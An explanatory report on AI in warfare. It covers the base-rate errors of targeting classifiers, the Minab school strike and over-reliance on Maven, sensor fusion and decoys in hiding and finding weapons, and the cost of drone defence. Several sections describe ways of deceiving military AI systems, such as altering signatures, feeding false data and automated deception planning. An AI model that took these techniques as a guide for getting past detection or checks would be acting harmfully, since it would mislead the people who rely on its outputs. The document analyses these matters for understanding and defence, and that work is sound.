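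### Why rare targets cause so many errors

The Lavender figure describes the list, nine-tenths of which was supposedly correct. A developer who calls a classifier 90 per cent accurate may be making a much weaker claim, that it correctly labels 90 per cent of militants and 90 per cent of civilians. Two systems described as 90 per cent accurate in these different senses can cause very different numbers of deaths.

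Suppose a city has a million adults, and 10,000 of them are militants. The classifier marks 9,000 of the militants. It also wrongly marks 10 per cent of the 990,000 civilians, which is 99,000 people. The resulting list has 108,000 names, and only one in twelve belongs to a militant.

The result depends heavily on how common the real targets are:

| Share of people who are real targets | Share of the list that is correct |
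|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% |

The same software could therefore work well on vehicles near the front line, where most are military, but be disastrous in a city. For nine-tenths of the list in the example to be correct, the classifier could wrongly mark no more than about one civilian in a thousand.

Human review can help a lot if the reviewers bring new information. Suppose a reviewer checks all 108,000 names and is also right 90 per cent of the time about both militants and civilians. That leaves 8,100 militants and 9,900 civilians, so the list is still more than half wrong. A second reviewer of the same quality would leave 7,290 militants and 990 civilians, and 88 per cent of the list would be correct. But this assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. If they both read the same faulty file, they will probably both approve the same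 wrong name.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* puts the toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers. Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as coming from an American Tomahawk cruise missile, which Iran does not have.

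The school stood on land that was once part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Commercial satellite pictures show that by 2017 walls divided the school from the compound and the two had separate entrances. A picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings.

In July 2026, more than 120 days after the strike, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the findings of the Pentagon's investigation. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Explanations of how the strike happened come mostly from officials who spoke anonymously.

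These officials largely agree about the faulty record. Some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the school as a Guard Corps facility.

They disagree about AI's role in the error. Albergotti's sources, speaking in March, blamed the people who gather intelligence and maintain the target lists. The compound was a fixed site that had probably been on such a list for years, while the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti thinks AI probably wouldn't have made this error, since a closer look at satellite pictures or even an internet search could have revealed the school.

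A later Bloomberg report, summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, was less favourable about AI's role. Pentagon investigators reportedly found that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, gave a different account, saying that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-check old intelligence, but people ignored them for the sake of "expediency".

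None of this shows that an AI system picked the school. The Decoder reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that does not mean the school was among them. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that AI independently decided to attack the school. Most likely, people made the original mistake, and AI helped it go unnoticed by speeding up the work and giving some staff the impression that the checking was taken care of.

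Speed clearly mattered. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, Maven helped cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes. But the United States also chose to move that fast. Having one analyst spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 125 eight-hour shifts, which a military of that size could staff. Instead, the Pentagon had cut the teams whose job is to reduce civilian harm, and no member of those teams reviewed the Minab site.

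### Fewer mistakes or more strikes?

Supporters of military AI can fairly say that a better system would have saved the school. Albergotti compares autonomous weapons to self-driving cars, which cause some horrific accidents but fewer fatal ones than human drivers. Accurate weapons can also be smaller. An FPV drone carries at most about 1.5 kilograms of explosive, so it endangers fewer bystanders than a large bomb aimed at the same vehicle.

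The legal scholars Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett point out in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that a strike counts as technically precise if it hits its intended target, even when the target is a school. They argue that AI widens the range of people and buildings an army treats as targets, so the result is "not necessarily more accurate targeting, but more targets". They cite reports of around 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran.

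Both sides could be right, because the number of wrongful strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate. The United States had hit 5,500 targets in Iran by 11 March, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Suppose that without AI it would have hit 1,000 targets and got 2 per cent wrong, while with AI it got only 1 per cent wrong. AI would then have halved the error rate but raised wrongful strikes from 20 to 55. These error rates are invented, because no real ones are public. The death toll cannot settle the matter either, because nobody knows how many targets the United States would have struck without AI, or how long the war would have lasted.

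Some civilian deaths are deliberate, and more accurate drones would only make those attacks more effective. The Institute for the Study of War observes that FPV drone pilots can see exactly what they are about to hit, which should help them spare civilians. But Russian pilots have hit people who were clearly civilians so often that people call the practice a "human safari".

### What limits precision now

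Steering a weapon to a target that is in plain view and moving at a moderate speed is now easier than knowing what the target is and whether that will still be true when the weapon arrives. Better steering cannot make up for mistakes in identification. If 5 per cent of an army's chosen targets are wrong and its hit rate doubles, it will hit twice as many of both the right and the wrong targets.

Some of these errors should be fairly simple to fix. The Pentagon could connect its databases and compare every fixed target with a recent image. Palantir has added a tool to Maven that looks for inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence, and the tool has reportedly found some. A school with a football pitch is an easy case for such a tool, because it stays in one place and nobody is trying to hide it.

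Fighters dressed as civilians and vehicles under camouflage are much harder to identify with AI. An opponent who knows that software is used to detect certain patterns can avoid them, or create them elsewhere to draw fire. Identifying these targets depends at least as much on fresh observations as on better algorithms, and opponents will try to avoid being observed.

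## Can a weapon stay hidden when AI also improves detection?

AI helps people both find and hide weapons. Searchers can combine more sensors and look through far more data than before. Hiders can plan better deceptions, search for better materials and build weapons that need no radio link. Ships and vehicles in the open have become harder to hide, but no navy has publicly shown that it can track submarines across an ocean. Few weapons can be truly invisible, so those that stay hidden in future will probably rely mostly on being hard to tell apart from other things.

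### Signals and noise

A submarine hunter's sensors measure things like how loud the sea is at a certain pitch. Waves, whales and passing ships affect these readings too, so the crew has to pick a threshold and investigate only the readings above it. Lowering the threshold catches more submarines but wastes more time on false alarms such as whales. The crew can reduce both missed submarines and false alarms only with a stronger signal or less noise.

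Halving the strength of a submarine's signal can reduce its chance of being detected by more than half. Suppose the noise follows a bell curve, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of submarines and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of places that contain none. If engineers halve the signal, the sensor will detect only 35 per cent of submarines at the same threshold. Searchers could lower the threshold to detect 99 per cent again, but they would then get a false alarm in 35 per cent of empty places.

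Searchers can make up for a weak signal by combining readings, which engineers call sensor fusion. Averaging readings from n similar sensors improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of √n, if the noise at each sensor is independent. So four sensors make up for a signal half as strong, but a signal one-tenth as strong would require a hundred. Combining different kinds of sensor also helps, because a warm rock may look like an engine on a heat camera but not on radar.

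### The case for a transparent battlefield

Senior American officers have been predicting a transparent battlefield since the 1990s. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025) quotes Ronald Fogleman, who said in 1996, when he was head of the US Air Force, that in the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to find and target anything that moves on the surface of the earth. That period is over, and the prediction has come true only in some places, such as the front line in Ukraine. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) claims that commanders at the highest levels can now see an individual soldier.

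Those who expect AI to make hidden weapons easier to find point out that satellites, drones and phones already collect far more data than human analysts can look at. AI can search all of it and connect a faint radar return with an intercepted message and a photograph. It could also narrow the search by learning the routines of missile crews, such as which roads they use when they disperse. Lin quotes the political scientist James Johnson, who expects AI to make hunting for mobile nuclear weapons "faster, cheaper, and more effective than before".

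Recent wars give this view some support. The United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, with AI helping to plan its operations, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). This figure shows that American forces could produce targets quickly, but not how many weapons they failed to find.

### Ten submarines in a million cells

Even a very good detector can raise mostly false alarms when it searches a large area for a few objects. Suppose a network divides the ocean into a million cells, ten of which contain a submarine. The network detects 99 per cent of submarines and raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of empty cells. On each scan, it finds about ten submarines and raises about a thousand false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is real. The list of suspected militants in the earlier example included so many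 civilians for the same reason.

Somebody then has to check the alarms before the submarines leave their cells. If the million cells covered all the world's oceans, each would be about 19 kilometres across, and a submarine travelling at 5 knots would cross one in about two hours. In that time, twenty aircraft that each checked one alarm an hour could check 40 of the 1,010 alarms and would find 0.4 submarines on average.

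The picture improves dramatically as the false alarm rate falls:

| False alarm rate | Submarines detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 10 | 100 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 10 | 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 10 | 1 | 91% |

In the last row, the aircraft could check every alarm within an hour. A seemingly tiny change in the false alarm rate can therefore turn a useless network into a very dangerous one.

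Sensor fusion could in principle produce that change in a single step. If a second sensor of the same quality rechecks every alarm and its errors are independent of the first's, only one empty cell in a million will set off both. The pair will still detect 98 per cent of the submarines. But if half of the whales and wrecks that set off the first sensor also set off the second, about 500 false alarms will remain.

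Decoys are dangerous to searchers because engineers can design them to fool several sensors at once. The next table starts from the best network above, with a false alarm rate of one in a million, and adds decoys:

| Decoys in the water | Share of decoys that fool the network | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 91% |
| 100 | 50% | 51 | 16% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 1,001 | 1% |
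| 2,000 | 1% | 21 | 32% |

Two thousand fairly convincing decoys would therefore cancel a thousandfold improvement in the network. They would do much less against a network that could recognise 99 per cent of them. Keeping that many at sea would also be hard, since each would have to move and sound like a submarine for months. Decoys are much easier to use on land, where an inflatable launcher can sit in a barn until someone needs it.

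These figures leave out what searchers learn over time. A whale that sets off one alarm will probably not behave like a submarine for the next six hours, so searchers can rule out many false alarms by tracking each contact. But the hider can also move the decoys during that time.

### How AI helps the hider

Hiders can weaken their signal, confuse the software that interprets it or add false signals.

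AI could help hide weapons by finding better coatings, which Pruet and colleagues listed among the possible advances. It already lets some drones steer themselves without having to send video back to a pilot, so receivers that detect drones by their radio signals may miss them. These drones still make noise, give off heat and reflect radar. Terminal guidance removes the video signal only for the last part of the flight, unless the drone also finds its own way to the area.

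Confusing the software is a more recent idea. The Australian Department of Defence's *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (2021) described AI's main military use for the near future as "find and fool", because AI is excellent at finding objects in clutter but easy to deceive. Singer and Graham (2025), in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive*, report that Chinese troops are learning to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors so that an opponent's AI misidentifies them. The troops also practise feeding false data to enemy systems and swamping them with noise.

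A 2022 RAND report found that patterns computed to hide an object from an AI system are less of a threat than academic papers imply. Researchers have shown that such patterns can work, but in the field the hider would need to know a lot about the enemy's system to design one, and cheaper methods often work better. A tarpaulin, for example, hides a tank from a camera whatever software the enemy uses. The report added that combining different types of sensor reduces the risk further.

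False signals can take very little effort to produce. A soldier who fought at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine describes one case in War on the Rocks' *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*. In January 2025, his unit did not know whether Russian troops had taken a trench it was due to occupy the next day. He knew the Russians were listening to the radio, so he pretended to be in the trench and called for help. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers leaving a bunker to search the trench, which revealed who held the position. The unit later used the same trick to draw attention away from evacuations.

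This deception fooled people. The author, who now runs a company that makes decoys, says he has proposed its effect on automated classifiers but not observed it. He suggests judging a decoy by whether the enemy spends more attacking it than the deceiver spent making it, and by whether it gives the deceiver's forces more freedom to act.

### Geist's fog-of-war machine

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, has developed the fullest argument that AI will favour hiders. In *Military Deception*, Geist and Blumenthal (2019) proposed a "fog of war machine", software that plans deception automatically. Armies had mostly left deception to talented amateurs. The British planners who helped convince Germany that the Allies would land at Calais instead of Normandy reportedly worked like students planning a hoax. Commanders were often reluctant to commit troops and equipment to such schemes, which could backfire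 if the enemy saw through them.

A fog-of-war machine would start from a model of its owner's forces, which the owner can build from complete and accurate records. It would compare how real and fake units appear to enemy sensors and choose the movements, decoys and radio messages that leave the enemy most uncertain. The enemy has to model those same forces from whatever its sensors pick up, including the fakes.

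Geist and Blumenthal also considered using AI to make everything ambiguous, which would not require a decoy to look exactly like a launcher. They illustrated the idea with a computer-generated image that resembles a room at first glance but contains no recognisable object. An army might arrange real equipment, decoys and radio traffic so that neither people nor software could make sense of the whole. Methods for spotting fakes would help little, because they need authentic examples for comparison and the army could mix false signals into its ordinary traffic.

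Geist's 2023 book, *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, gives two theoretical reasons why collecting more data may not remove uncertainty. Lin, who reviewed it favourably, explains both.

First, the data may be wrong. An agent may be lying or a sensor may be faulty, so analysts need some theory of which reports to ignore. They cannot get this theory from the reports alone, because any report that supports it may also be false. If the theory is wrong, even a perfect calculation will give the wrong answer.

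The second reason is that computers may not be able to match targets across several images before the targets move. Suppose a satellite photographs 20 identical trucks and photographs them again an hour later. There are about 2.4 quintillion ways to match the trucks in the first picture with those in the second, but mathematicians have found a shortcut that lets computers find the best match quickly. When analysts have to match three or more pictures together, the general problem is what computer scientists call NP-hard. Nobody knows a method that will solve every large case quickly, and most experts doubt that one exists.

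### What RAND's 2026 report found

Burdette and colleagues (2026) built on this argument in a RAND report, *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*. They divided warfare into four basic contests, including hiding versus finding, and asked how AI might change each one. Their analysis of hiding and finding is conceptual, based on the history of deception and the theory of computation rather than on field tests.

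The report accepts much of the case for transparency. According to its key findings, reprinted by Homeland Security News Wire, AI will improve finding by quickly combining and analysing intelligence from a growing number of sensors. But the report expects hiders to respond, and concludes that more sophisticated hiding "could help offset advances in finding". This would take new methods and new investment in deception, since an army that kept hiding in the old ways would become easier to find.

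The report describes what a fog-of-war machine might do in some detail, according to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*. The software could

- direct groups of physical and electronic decoys,
- time troop movements for gaps in satellite coverage,
- generate fake radio traffic,
- reveal some real forces on purpose to add to the confusion.

The last of these is perhaps the cleverest. An enemy that finds only fakes will learn to ignore what it sees and look elsewhere, but showing it a real tank now and then keeps it checking the decoys.

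Burdette and colleagues are most confident that even a superintelligent AI could not analyse information it does not have, or escape the basic limits on reasoning under uncertainty. They are much less definite about who will gain the advantage. They call their work a "preliminary assessment" and say that researchers are still at an early stage of understanding how AI will change war. They advise the US military to experiment with AI tools for deception and to assume that its opponents will adapt. This advice would be sensible even if their forecast turned out to be somewhat wrong.

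Geist is one of the report's seven authors, so its agreement with his book is not independent confirmation.

### How well does Geist's argument hold up?

The argument about computation is weaker than it appears. Lin points out that it applies to the worst cases, which commanders may rarely face. Finding a nearly optimal solution can also take far less work than finding the best one, and an attacker with a powerful enough weapon doesn't need to know a truck's exact position. But someone who understood the shortcuts in the enemy's software could try to create cases where they fail.

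More data can also make matching easier. The 20 trucks are hard to match only because an hour passed between the photographs. If a drone filmed them continuously, each truck would barely move between frames and the software could follow it. Geist's argument is therefore strongest where searchers get only occasional glimpses, as they do of submarines and of launchers deep inside a large country, and weakest near a front line that drones watch all day.

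The argument about unreliable data holds up better, because faster computers don't make a false report true. In one recent case, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system made this mistake despite having access to both signals intelligence and open-source data, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target*.

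But hiders cannot fake everything equally well. To fool a camera, a radar and a heat sensor together, a decoy truck needs the right shape, enough metal and a warm engine. If it never moves and nobody brings it fuel, software that monitors it for a week may identify it as a fake. Each additional sensor makes a convincing decoy more expensive, and eventually it could cost as much as a real truck.

Lin's best argument for the hider is that a country can test its own camouflage. It can photograph its launchers with its own satellites, run the pictures through its own AI and keep changing the camouflage until the software fails to find them. The attacker has to plan without knowing what these tests revealed. This advantage is limited, because the hider doesn't know everything about the attacker's sensors either. If the attacker finds a way to see through the camouflage, it will keep that secret,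 and the hider may go on relying on camouflage that no longer works.

Whether a weapon stays hidden also depends on how fast detection improves. In the past, militaries generally had years to respond to new sensors, as when air forces answered radar with jamming and low-level flight. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, the security analysts Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani warned that very fast AI progress could give countries too little time to adapt. For example, if better sensors arrive in two years but good decoys take five, a country's weapons could be exposed for three years.

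Geist gives good reasons to doubt that AI will make everything visible, but he does not show that hiders will win any particular contest. There is little public evidence of AI-planned deception defeating AI-assisted search in a real war. Geist and Blumenthal expected the effects to be unpredictable, since deception can help an attacker as easily as a defender.

Deception can also harm civilians. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) asks who is responsible if an enemy bombs civilians because false signals convinced it that troops were there.

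### What is becoming easier or harder to hide

Size, movement and surroundings matter more than whether an object contains AI. The table gives a rough judgement of where things stand.

| Object | Trend | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warships on the surface | Harder to hide | Satellites can search the open sea, and a large ship is difficult to disguise |
| Troops and vehicles near a front line | Harder | Drones watch them almost constantly |
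| Anything that transmits by radio | Harder | Software can sort through huge numbers of signals |
| Mobile missile launchers far from the front | Contested | Better satellite searches compete with decoys, tunnels and frequent moves |
| Submarines | Little public sign of change | Water blocks light and radar, and the search area is vast |
| Small drones that steer themselves | Easier | They are small and need not transmit |
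| The time and place of an attack | Easier in some cases | False signals can suggest a different plan |

A 2022 article in The Strategy Bridge said that satellite tracking had made surface ships' locations largely visible, while submarines remained as hard to see as ever. But it also described false reports of warships' positions. A searcher who relied on them would have looked in the wrong place, although a satellite image could have shown that the reports were false.

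Countries and inspectors are in a similar contest over secret nuclear programmes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) simulates what happens if AI improves concealment faster than detection. Inspectors could become increasingly unsure of what they have missed, though investment in detection could still narrow the gap.

Decoys help a force that is waiting to retaliate more than they help an attacker who wants complete surprise. A missile submarine can survive among a hundred decoys even if the enemy knows that one of the contacts is real. But a hundred objects flying towards a city will raise the alarm whichever of them carries a warhead, so the attacker has to make the weapon very hard to detect or make its approach look routine.

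## Can defences stop AI-guided drones and missiles?

Most attackers today send so many weapons that the defender runs short of ways to stop them, rather than trying to hide the weapons in flight. In 2026, defenders in Ukraine and the Persian Gulf usually stopped 70 to 95 per cent of the drones and missiles fired at them, according to their own governments. Some nearly always got through, and shooting down the rest often cost far more than launching them.

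These figures are only limited evidence of how well defences would stop AI-guided weapons because, as far as is publicly known, most of the long-range drones counted fly to coordinates that the crew enters before launch. The figures show how well defences cope with large numbers and high speeds, which AI-guided weapons could also have, but not how defences would cope with thousands of weapons that pick their own routes and targets.

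### The layers of a defence

Armies arrange their defences in layers, so that a weapon that gets past one still has to get past the others.

Jamming is among the cheapest defences, because one jammer can disrupt the radio links or satellite navigation of fifty drones as easily as those of one. But it works badly against drones that use AI to guide themselves in the last part of their flight. Drones can also avoid jamming without AI by trailing a fibre-optic cable back to the pilot. Iran has used drones of this kind, according to a Fox News summary of a 2026 report by JINSA, a Washington think tank that favours close military ties between the United States and Israel.

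Guns fire cheap ammunition and work no matter how a drone is guided, but each gun protects only a few square kilometres, and several drones arriving together can overwhelm it. They can also overwhelm a laser, because it must usually stay on each drone for several seconds to burn through it. Fog also weakens the beam. Microwave weapons can disable the electronics of many drones at once, but only at short range. Armies have few laser or microwave weapons in service so far.

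Nets and concrete shelters need no ammunition. They protect well against small warheads but poorly against large ones, and a drone with computer vision might find a gap in the net. Attackers build shelters too. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* describes satellite images of more than 20 new drone shelters at a Russian-held airfield in Crimea.

Interceptor drones chase other drones and ram them or explode beside them. Ukraine's Sting, for example, flies at over 300 km/h and can reach targets about 25 kilometres away. Each interceptor can destroy only one drone, so the defender needs many of them, as well as radar to guide the pilots towards their targets. A Ukrainian commander with the call sign Phoenix told Military Times (*Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor*, 2026) that the unit most needed better radar. Its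 pilots mostly fly by hand because AI features are nice, "but sometimes they just aren't working".

Only large interceptor missiles, such as the American Patriot, can stop ballistic missiles, which fall on their targets at several times the speed of sound. Each interceptor costs millions of dollars, and factories make them slowly. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has several kinds of air defence systems for different altitudes. Fainberg and Fadlon (2026), in *The UAE's First Sustained Air Defense Stress Test*, list American systems that reach up to about 150 kilometres, South Korean and Israeli systems for lower altitudes, and Russian and Emirati systems for drones near the ground. Buying from so many countries makes the UAE less dependent on any one supplier, but it also makes it harder to get the systems to work together.

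A defender can also destroy weapons before launch. Iran's launches fell steeply after the first four days of its 2026 war with the United States and Israel, and the Israeli military said it had disabled 70 per cent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by day 16. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* adds that Iran may have been saving its missiles, or struggling to give orders after losing its leaders. Drones are harder to destroy on the ground because they can be small and easy to move. A Shahed, the Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia also uses, weighs about 200 kilograms and takes off from a rail on a pickup truck, which can then drive away. An attacker can also avoid most layers of defence by smuggling drones close to the target before launch, as Ukraine did in Operation Spiderweb.

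Each layer of defence reduces the number of drones the next layer has to stop. Suppose jamming stops 40 per cent of drones, guns stop 30 per cent of the remainder and interceptor drones stop 60 per cent of what is left. Out of 100 drones, about 17 get through (100 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.4). If the attacker switches to autonomous drones that are immune to jamming, 28 get through, an increase of two-thirds, even though the other layers work as well as before.

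All of these layers except nets and shelters depend on knowing what is in the air. The Jerusalem Post (2026), describing the same JINSA report, says Iranian strikes on radars and communications showed that sensors were the most vulnerable part of the defence. Crowded skies also cause errors. In Kuwait, air-defence crews shot down three American F-15E fighters after mistaking them for enemy aircraft.

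### Interception rates in 2025 and 2026

The interception rates below come mostly from governments or militaries at war, which have reasons to make their defences look good. CTech's *Israel stopped 86% of missiles and 99% of drones in Iran conflict* gives the Israeli figures for the twelve-day war of June 2025. Asianet Newsable compares the Gulf states in the first days of the 2026 war. *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles* (Harding, 2026) cites an intelligence assessment of attacks by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Ukrainian figures come from *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (Kossov, 2026) and from two General Staff announcements reported by UA.News, in *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) and *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

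| Defender and period | Attacking weapons | Share stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, June 2025 | Ballistic missiles | 86% | CTech |
| Israel, June 2025 | Drones | 99% | CTech |
| UAE, February–April 2026 | Ballistic missiles and drones | Over 95% | Fainberg and Fadlon |
| Qatar, March 2026 | Missiles | 97% | Asianet Newsable |
| Qatar, March 2026 | Drones | 72% | Asianet Newsable |
| Saudi Arabia, five months of 2026 | Houthi attacks | 91% (252 of 278) | Harding |
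| Ukraine, December 2025 | All air attacks | 80% | Kossov |
| Ukraine, March 2026 | All air attacks | 90% | Kossov |
| Ukraine, October 2026 | Shahed-type drones | 75% | UA.News |
| Ukraine, 22–28 November 2026 | Drones, including decoys | 83% | UA.News |

The Emirati figure is probably the least certain. Fainberg and Fadlon note that wartime censorship makes it hard to verify, and that the UAE's defences struggled more with masses of cheap drones than with ballistic missiles. According to CSIS, some Gulf states reported interception rates of 80 to 90 per cent. It is often unclear how governments count missiles they ignored because they were heading for empty desert. Stopping a foam-and-plywood decoy also raises Ukraine's rate as much as stopping an armed drone.

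Ukraine's rate fell between March and October mainly because Russia changed its drones. It now launches large numbers of jet-powered Shaheds, which can reach 650 km/h, about twice the speed of the Sting. In October Ukraine still stopped 89 per cent of the propeller-driven kind, but only 66 per cent of the jets. Its record against the jets has improved quickly since September, when it stopped about 55 per cent of them, according to UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* (2026). The number getting through has hardly changed, because Russia has launched more:

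| Period | Jet drones launched | Share stopped | Got through |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 | 2,730 | 55% | about 1,200 |
| October 2026 | about 3,900 | 66% | about 1,300 |
| Late November 2026, scaled up from one week to a month | about 4,800 | 77% | about 1,100 |

The number of October launches is an estimate calculated from the General Staff's percentages, and one week in November may not be typical. Daily results vary widely. On 30 September, the Ukrainian Air Force reported stopping 84 per cent of jet drones, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026), while the September average was 55 per cent. Fog, the size of the attack and a shortage of missiles all affect the rate. A drone that gets through may still miss its target. On the night of 2 November, Ukraine failed to stop 39 of 193 drones, and strikes hit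 26 places.

### What it costs to stop a drone

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender must spend to neutralise one extra weapon, divided by what that weapon cost the attacker. Military Times gives a price of as little as $35,000 for a Shahed attack drone. For interceptors, it gives prices of over $3 million for a Patriot missile, slightly over $1 million for a missile from the smaller NASAMS system, and $3,000 to $5,000 for a Ukrainian interceptor drone.

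The table divides each interceptor's price by its success rate and assumes, generously, that the expensive missiles never miss.

| Interceptor | Price | Success rate | Cost per Shahed stopped | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3 million | 100% | $3 million | 86 |
| NASAMS missile | $1 million | 100% | $1 million | 29 |
| Interceptor drone, official success rate | $4,000 | 60% | $6,700 | 0.19 |
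| Interceptor drone, kills per flight | $4,000 | 24% | $16,800 | 0.48 |

The last two rows differ because Ukrainian officials cite a success rate above 60 per cent, while the army's totals for February 2026 show about 6,300 flights and just over 1,500 drones destroyed, or roughly one for every four flights. The official rate may count only the interceptors that reached a target. The real cost probably lies between the two rows, since an interceptor that finds nothing can sometimes land and fly again. By either estimate, Ukraine spends less on stopping a propeller-driven Shahed than Russia spends on building one.

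Interceptor drones barely existed a few years ago. Ukraine made 100,000 of them in 2025, and by February 2026 they accounted for a third of the Russian aerial targets it destroyed and more than 70 per cent of the Shaheds shot down over Kyiv.

The Gulf states had few such drones when Iran attacked. Analysts quoted in Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* (2026) estimated that each interception cost 20 times as much as the Iranian drone. That is far below the ratio of 86, partly because the Gulf states generally saved their Patriots for missiles and used helicopters, fighter aircraft and short-range systems against Iran's drones. The ratio of 86 describes the worst case, because firing a Patriot at a Shahed is a last resort.

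Jet-powered drones have pushed Ukraine's interception costs back up. Stopping one can cost from $2,000 to $4 million depending on the method, according to Mukhina (2026), in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save $25,000*. A member of the Ukrainian parliament's defence committee said that engineers can build interceptors that are fast enough to catch these drones, but that making them cheaply in large numbers is much harder (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*, 2026). Decoys also worsen the cost ratio. If a decoy costs $5,000, an invented figure, even a $6,700 interception costs more than the decoy it destroys.

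The cost ratio leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Spending $3 million to save a power station that would take a year to rebuild is a good decision, however cheap the drone was, unless it leaves the defender with no missile for the next attack. For defence against ballistic missiles, producing enough interceptors is therefore a more serious problem than their cost. In March 2026 the US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said that Iran could make 100 missiles a month while the United States could make "six or seven interceptors" (Semafor's *Gulf officials insist weapons systems are well stocked amid questions* (2026)). Rubio was defending the decision to go to war, so he may have chosen figures that made the gap look large, but the shortage is real. Israel and the United States had already used up a large part of their interceptors in June 2025, when Iran fired 574 ballistic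 missiles in twelve days, according to JINSA's *Shielded by Fire* (2025).

### When an attack exceeds the number of interceptors

Suppose 100 drones attack a city that has 80 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. If the city fires each interceptor at a different drone, it stops 64 drones on average and 36 get through. Those 36 are the 20 drones that had no interceptor fired at them and, on average, 16 that interceptors failed to stop.

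If the attacker sends 200 drones instead, the interceptors still stop 64, and 136 get through. Doubling the attack almost quadruples the damage because all the extra drones are unopposed. The interception rate drops from 64 to 32 per cent, even though the interceptors are just as good.

The defender can buy more interceptors or better ones:

| Interceptors | Success rate | Time for a second shot? | Drones that get through, out of 100 |
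|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | No | 36 |
| 80 | 90% | No | 28 |
| 80 | 100% | No | 20 |
| 100 | 80% | No | 20 |
| 120 | 80% | No | 17 |
| 120 | 80% | Yes | 4 |
| 200 | 80% | No | 4 |

If a defender has 80 interceptors with an 80% success rate against 100 drones, adding ten interceptors or raising the success rate by ten percentage points would stop eight more drones. But even with a 100% success rate, 80 interceptors would let 20 drones through.

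Defenders need far fewer interceptors if they have time to see which drones survived the first shot before firing again. Against 100 drones, a defender who can fire once at each and then again at the survivors needs 120 interceptors to limit the number getting through to 4. A defender without time to check has to send two interceptors at every drone from the start, and needs 200 for the same result. Fast drones are harder to hit and leave less time for a second shot. Drones that arrive all at once also leave less time, and AI could help an attacker coordinate their arrival.

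AI could also help defenders avoid wasting interceptors. If the 80 crews each picked a drone at random without talking to one another, three crews would fire at some drones and none at others, and about 53 drones would get through instead of 36. With software assigning targets, the same number of interceptors would stop those 17 extra drones. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) credits Ukraine's success partly to software of this kind and to sensor fusion.

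Decoys now make up roughly a third of Russia's mass attacks. If 33 of the 100 drones are decoys and the defender can't tell decoys from armed drones, about 24 of the 67 armed drones get through. If Russia sent only the 67 armed drones, about 11 would get through, even if the defender had no time for second looks.

In practice, attackers try to saturate defences. On 1 March 2026, Iran launched 867 drones and 339 missiles at the Gulf states. For the next week it launched between 190 and 392 weapons a day, enough to keep the defenders firing.

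### Quantity against quality

Burdette and colleagues concluded in a January 2026 report for RAND that AI favours many cheap weapons over a few excellent ones. ScienceBlog describes an example in which 300 autonomous fighters lose to 950 simpler ones, even though each of the 300 is nine times as lethal as each opponent.

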